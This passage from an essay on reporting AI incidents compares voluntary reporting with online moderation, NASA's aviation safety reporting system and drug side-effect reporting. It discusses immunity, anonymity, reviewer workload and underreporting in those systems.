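A legal duty specifies who must file the first report and by when, so a frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident can't leave the reporting to a competitor, a journalist or a public database. This removes one cause of diffused responsibility, at least among companies that take the fines seriously. Mission Local quotes a California legislator who said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

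The nurse's case shows how much these laws leave out. If she catches the wrong dose in time, nobody is harmed, so it is neither a critical safety incident nor, in the EU, a serious incident. If the child fell seriously ill, a developer covered by the EU's rules might have to report it, but only if someone told the developer. With an open-weight model, the pharmacy, the family and the hospital might be the only ones able to do that.

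Voluntary reports are therefore still the main way to learn about small harms, near misses and failures that developers can't see. Researchers can send these reports through tools such as FLARE-AI, and public databases can record the cases that reach the news, but neither the tools nor the databases can require a company to act.

The states could make their public channels more useful without changing what developers must report. They could require their AI offices to tell each person who files a report, within ten days, whether the office has accepted it, rejected it or passed it to someone else. The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires a response to notices of illegal content, is a precedent. The nurse's report would probably go to the pharmacy and a health regulator, since neither state's AI office is likely to know much about children's medicines.

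## How far moderation is a guide to AI incidents

The law leaves most small harms and near misses to voluntary reporting, so it matters how much the people who run AI reporting systems can learn from volunteer moderators. The argument that they can learn a lot goes as follows:

1. Moderation and AI incident reporting both depend on unpaid witnesses and reviewers.
2. The same pressures act on these people in both settings.
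3. So remedies that help in moderation should also help in AI incident reporting.

Online moderation and AI incident reporting both rely on unpaid witnesses. Nobody pays a nurse to report a wrong dose or a League of Legends player to report an insult. Only some reviewers are unpaid, however. Volunteers do most of the moderating on Reddit and check curl's security reports, but AI developers and government offices pay the people who read the reports they receive. The comparison therefore fits public databases and open-source projects best.

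Some evidence suggests that the pressures are similar too. curl's maintainers refused vulnerability reports for a month because they needed a rest, and submissions that were hard to classify piled up at the AI Incident Database. But there seems to be no survey of AI incident editors like those of Reddit moderators, so it is unclear how many editors burn out, or why.

A remedy that works in moderation may still fail for AI incidents, because it can depend on something that only moderation has. The form for banned Reddit users is one of the few remedies that researchers tested with random assignment. It reduced moderators' workload mainly because most users never completed it. A form that collects warnings about dangerous doses would fail if most users never completed it.

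### Where the two differ

A moderator can usually fix a problem by removing the bad post, whereas an incident editor can publish a record or warn a company but cannot repair the model. Findings about how reviewers sort reports still apply, because people duplicate work and skip hard cases whether or not they can fix the problem. But clearing a queue of incident reports achieves less, because the faults may remain. Mastodon is a better guide on this point than Reddit, since its moderators often have to persuade the people who run another server to act.

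A post is also visible to others, and the moderator reads the same words as the person who reported it. A chatbot may give a wrong answer in one conversation out of fifty, and the only person who sees it may believe it. Diffusion of responsibility is probably weaker when only one person can see the problem, though it can return when many customers encounter the same fault. Failure to notice the problem is a bigger obstacle than in moderation, because a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer is much harder to recognise than an insult.

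Moderators are usually recruited from the community they moderate. People who report AI failures may have nothing in common except having used a product that failed, so recruitment is likely to be even harder than on Wikipedia. Findings about witnesses apply better to AI incidents, because the players in a League of Legends match are often strangers too. Findings about conflict between moderators also apply, since any group that shares a queue can quarrel.

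Most neglected posts do limited harm, although threats and child sexual abuse material are exceptions. One neglected AI report can matter far more if it describes a fault in a model that thousands of businesses use. Suppose that five of the 5,200 reports that the ten volunteers receive in a year describe a danger to life, and that the volunteers decide 95% of all reports, chosen without regard to urgency. They would have a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) of missing at least one of the five, even though 95% would be a good rate for a forum. So the tendency to avoid hard cases, as on Community Notes, is more worrying in AI reporting, and remedies that sacrifice some reports, such as closing the queue for a month, are riskier.

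### Aviation's alternative

Aviation uses paid experts, rather than volunteers, to read reports. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Hooey, 2021) recounts that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instruction six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, which had no way to share the warning with other airlines.

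The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, responded by setting up a reporting programme. According to Koteskey's *ASRS Reporting*, it soon asked the space agency NASA to run the programme because it expected pilots to report more if the regulator never learned who they were. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA still pays for it, but NASA keeps the reporters' identities from the FAA and from employers.

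Reporting can also protect the reporter from penalties. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a regulation and reports it within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, though the FAA may still find that the pilot broke the regulation. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, or anyone whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

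Immunity protects only the person who files a report, so a co-pilot who shared in a mistake has a reason to file even if the captain already has. This removes much of the volunteer's dilemma.

Two analysts read each report within five working days and decide how much further work it needs. They combine reports about the same event and may phone the reporter for details. NASA then removes names, companies and other identifying information, destroys the original and adds the most useful reports to a public database. By 2024 ASRS had never revealed a reporter's identity, according to Koteskey.

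The FAA is still extending this kind of protection elsewhere. In October 2026, it shielded from public records requests most of the safety information that companies volunteer through a government-industry partnership (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The order excludes reckless conduct and deliberate falsification, and the FAA can still publish data that doesn't identify anyone.

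### What the paid experts can manage

ASRS generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA (2026). NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, puts the annual number at 126,000. Airlines forward 107,100 of these (85%) from their internal reporting programmes, and individuals submit only about 18,900 directly through ASRS's own form.

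NASA pays a contractor about $3 million a year to process the reports, or roughly $24 each. Labour accounts for $2.84 million of this. At $100 an hour, that would buy 28,400 hours, or less than 14 minutes per report, split between two analysts.

The current number of analysts does not appear to be public. Each has at least ten years' experience in a field such as flying or air traffic control, and in 2023 their combined experience exceeded 600 years. If they averaged 25 years each, there would be about 24 of them. An older InvestigateWest article counted about ten part-time experts and reported that only 20% of reports were fully processed.

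The current share is also unclear but probably no higher, because the number of reports has grown faster than the staff. 楊 (2025), an investigator at Taiwan's transport safety board, explains in the conference report *參加「2024 國際飛安自願報告系統組織年會」出國報告* that ASRS fully codes only a few high-risk categories, such as near-collisions in the air and loss of control. For other reports, it keeps basic facts such as the date, place and type of aircraft.

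The ten volunteers could divide their work the same way. If two of them spent five minutes each on every report, reading all 100 would take about 17 of the group's 55 hours a week. That would leave almost two hours for each of the 20 most serious reports, but the other 80 would get little more than a category.

According to 楊, ASRS also does not tell individual reporters what happened to their reports, and only returns the top strip of the form as proof that they filed it. NASA addresses its feedback to pilots in general, mainly through a monthly newsletter that retells selected reports and gets over 1.5 million reads a year.

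By the measures used for responsive systems, ASRS therefore makes a first decision quickly but is poor at telling reporters the outcome. People still use it, and the number of reports has risen since 2015, when it was 92,228 (Koteskey and Hooey, 2024, *Part 135 and Business Operator Low Altitude Events*). Immunity probably helps, because it rewards pilots whether or not they hear back. The nurse gets no such reward, so an answer is one of the few things a database can offer her.

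### Warnings without authority

ASRS cannot repair an aircraft, just as an incident editor cannot repair a chatbot. When a report describes a serious hazard, ASRS analysts alert whoever can fix it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. One engineer reported that the Airbus A320 manual gave the wrong instructions for installing a part, an error that could have disabled a system that helps the aircraft slow down after landing. ASRS alerted the manufacturer, which corrected the manual.

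ASRS has sent over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. From 2006 to 2015 it sent 2,212 and received 939 responses, which NASA (2016) counts as a response rate of 42%. Several recipients can reply to the same alert, so fewer than 42% of alerts may have been answered. A recipient might also fix a problem without replying. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented.

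Aviation has also failed to act on warnings it already had. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National airport in Washington, killing 67 people. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, from the US accident investigators, the NTSB, says the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport, but did not analyse them sufficiently or act in time. FlightGlobal quotes the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying that the data came from a voluntary reporting system the FAA "could have used any time".

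Almost two years later, some of the hazards remained, according to the National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*. The report found that the FAA often corrected breaches of procedure without asking what had allowed the danger to develop, and did not consistently check whether its corrections worked. More money and better analysts would help an AI incident database sort its reports, but a developer could still ignore the database's warnings.

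### Professionals who stay silent

Pilots and other flight crew on scheduled airlines send 52% of ASRS reports, while maintenance workers send 3.3%. Reports from people who build aircraft are rarer still. Boeing's employees hardly ever report to ASRS, 楊 notes, although an expert panel found serious weaknesses in the company's safety culture in 2024. Operators of aviation reporting systems attribute such underreporting to fear of exposure, management reprisals and ridicule, and to doubt that anyone will act.

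A promise from the FAA doesn't protect employees from their employer. Engineers at an AI developer are in much the same position as Boeing's, so a system designed around pilots might not work for them. California requires large developers to let some staff report dangers anonymously, which addresses the fear of exposure, but employees still have to trust the company with the report.

*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites interviews in which pilots operating in Greece said that blame, stigma and career worries discouraged reporting. It also cites research on US commercial aviation in which past accidents helped predict the number of voluntary reports. A rise in reports may therefore mean that people are paying more attention, not that flying has become more dangerous.

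Participation can also fall in an established programme. Reports to one such programme, run by the US Air Force, were on course to drop 21%, from 688 in the 2024 fiscal year to 543 in 2025, according to The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026).

Nobody knows how many aviation incidents go unreported, but researchers have measured this for side effects of medicines. They compare the reports regulators receive with the reactions found by monitoring patients in hospitals or general practices. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a systematic review of 37 such studies from 12 countries, in which a median of 94% of reactions went unreported.

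One might expect doctors to report the worst reactions more often. The examples in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* vary widely.

| Reactions | Cases | Share reported |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, across Canada | 674 | 4% |
| Severe skin reactions at one Australian centre | 81 | 71.6% |
| Severe allergic reactions to medicines other than antimicrobials | 80 | 47.5% |

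The Canadian figure amounts to about 27 reports in six years. High rates are possible in some places. The Australian centre did much better, perhaps because its staff took a particular interest in these reactions. Elsewhere, ignorance is part of the problem. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020), a review of 13 studies, found that about a third of health professionals did not know how to report a reaction.

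A low reporting rate matters most when a harm is rare. If a drug injures 1,000 people and each injury has a 6% chance of producing a report, the regulator will receive about 60 reports, which should be enough to notice a problem. If a chatbot's fault injures ten people, the chance that nobody reports it at the same rate is 54% (0.94^10). People might report AI failures more or less often than side effects, but an ordinary chatbot user has less training than a doctor and a less obvious place to send a report.

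Drug regulators can also compare reports with prescriptions. Between 1998 and 2005, reports of serious reactions in the US increased four times faster than outpatient prescriptions, so more prescribing alone could not explain the rise. An AI incident database rarely knows how many people used a product, so it is hard to tell whether a chatbot has many reports because it is dangerous or because many people use it.

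### What AI lacks, and what aviation rarely faces

Immunity is valuable to pilots because the FAA can suspend their licences. Nobody needs a licence to use a chatbot or, in most cases, to build one, so a regulator has nothing comparable to offer. Safe harbours can protect researchers who break a developer's rules, but they don't benefit someone like the nurse, who broke no rules.

Pilots also have a personal interest in safety because a crash could kill them. An engineer who works on a chatbot is unlikely to be harmed by its advice about painkillers. Doctors don't take the drugs they prescribe either, and they report few side effects. The comparison between pilots and doctors is only suggestive, because aviation has no measured rate of under-reporting and doctors may fail to recognise a reaction.

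AI reporting could more easily borrow ASRS's use of employers to collect reports. A pharmacy that runs a chatbot already receives its customers' complaints. If it removed personal details and forwarded the serious complaints, people like the nurse would not need to know that an incident database exists. However, businesses might hold back complaints that embarrass them, so the database would still need its own reporting form.

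Moderation is a better guide than aviation to what happens when anyone can report anything. ASRS also accepts reports from any interested person, but most of its reporters are trained workers describing their own jobs. They often admit to mistakes, which does little to harm a rival. NASA (2021) stresses that ASRS is neither a whistleblowing system nor a means of holding people accountable. By contrast, the nurse's report accuses a company of giving dangerous advice, and the company has a reason to dispute it.

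AI incident databases may also attract people who want to harm a competitor, punish a company or win a political argument. Moderators have long dealt with partisan flags and mass complaints, and curl's team has dealt with fabricated evidence.

These cases are a reason not to copy ASRS in full. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* explains that NASA does not verify reports but passes them to authorities who can investigate. That is reasonable when the recipient is an airport that can inspect its own runway, but riskier for a public database that names a company, because an accusation can do damage before anyone checks it.

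If an AI incident database destroyed reporters' names, as NASA does for pilots, it could not recognise someone who keeps sending false reports or tell an honest reporter about a repair made months later. It could instead store contact details separately, where reviewers can't see them, delete them when the case closes, and keep a random code that links reports from the same person. This would protect reporters less well than NASA's method, since a leak or a court order could reveal their names while a case was still open.
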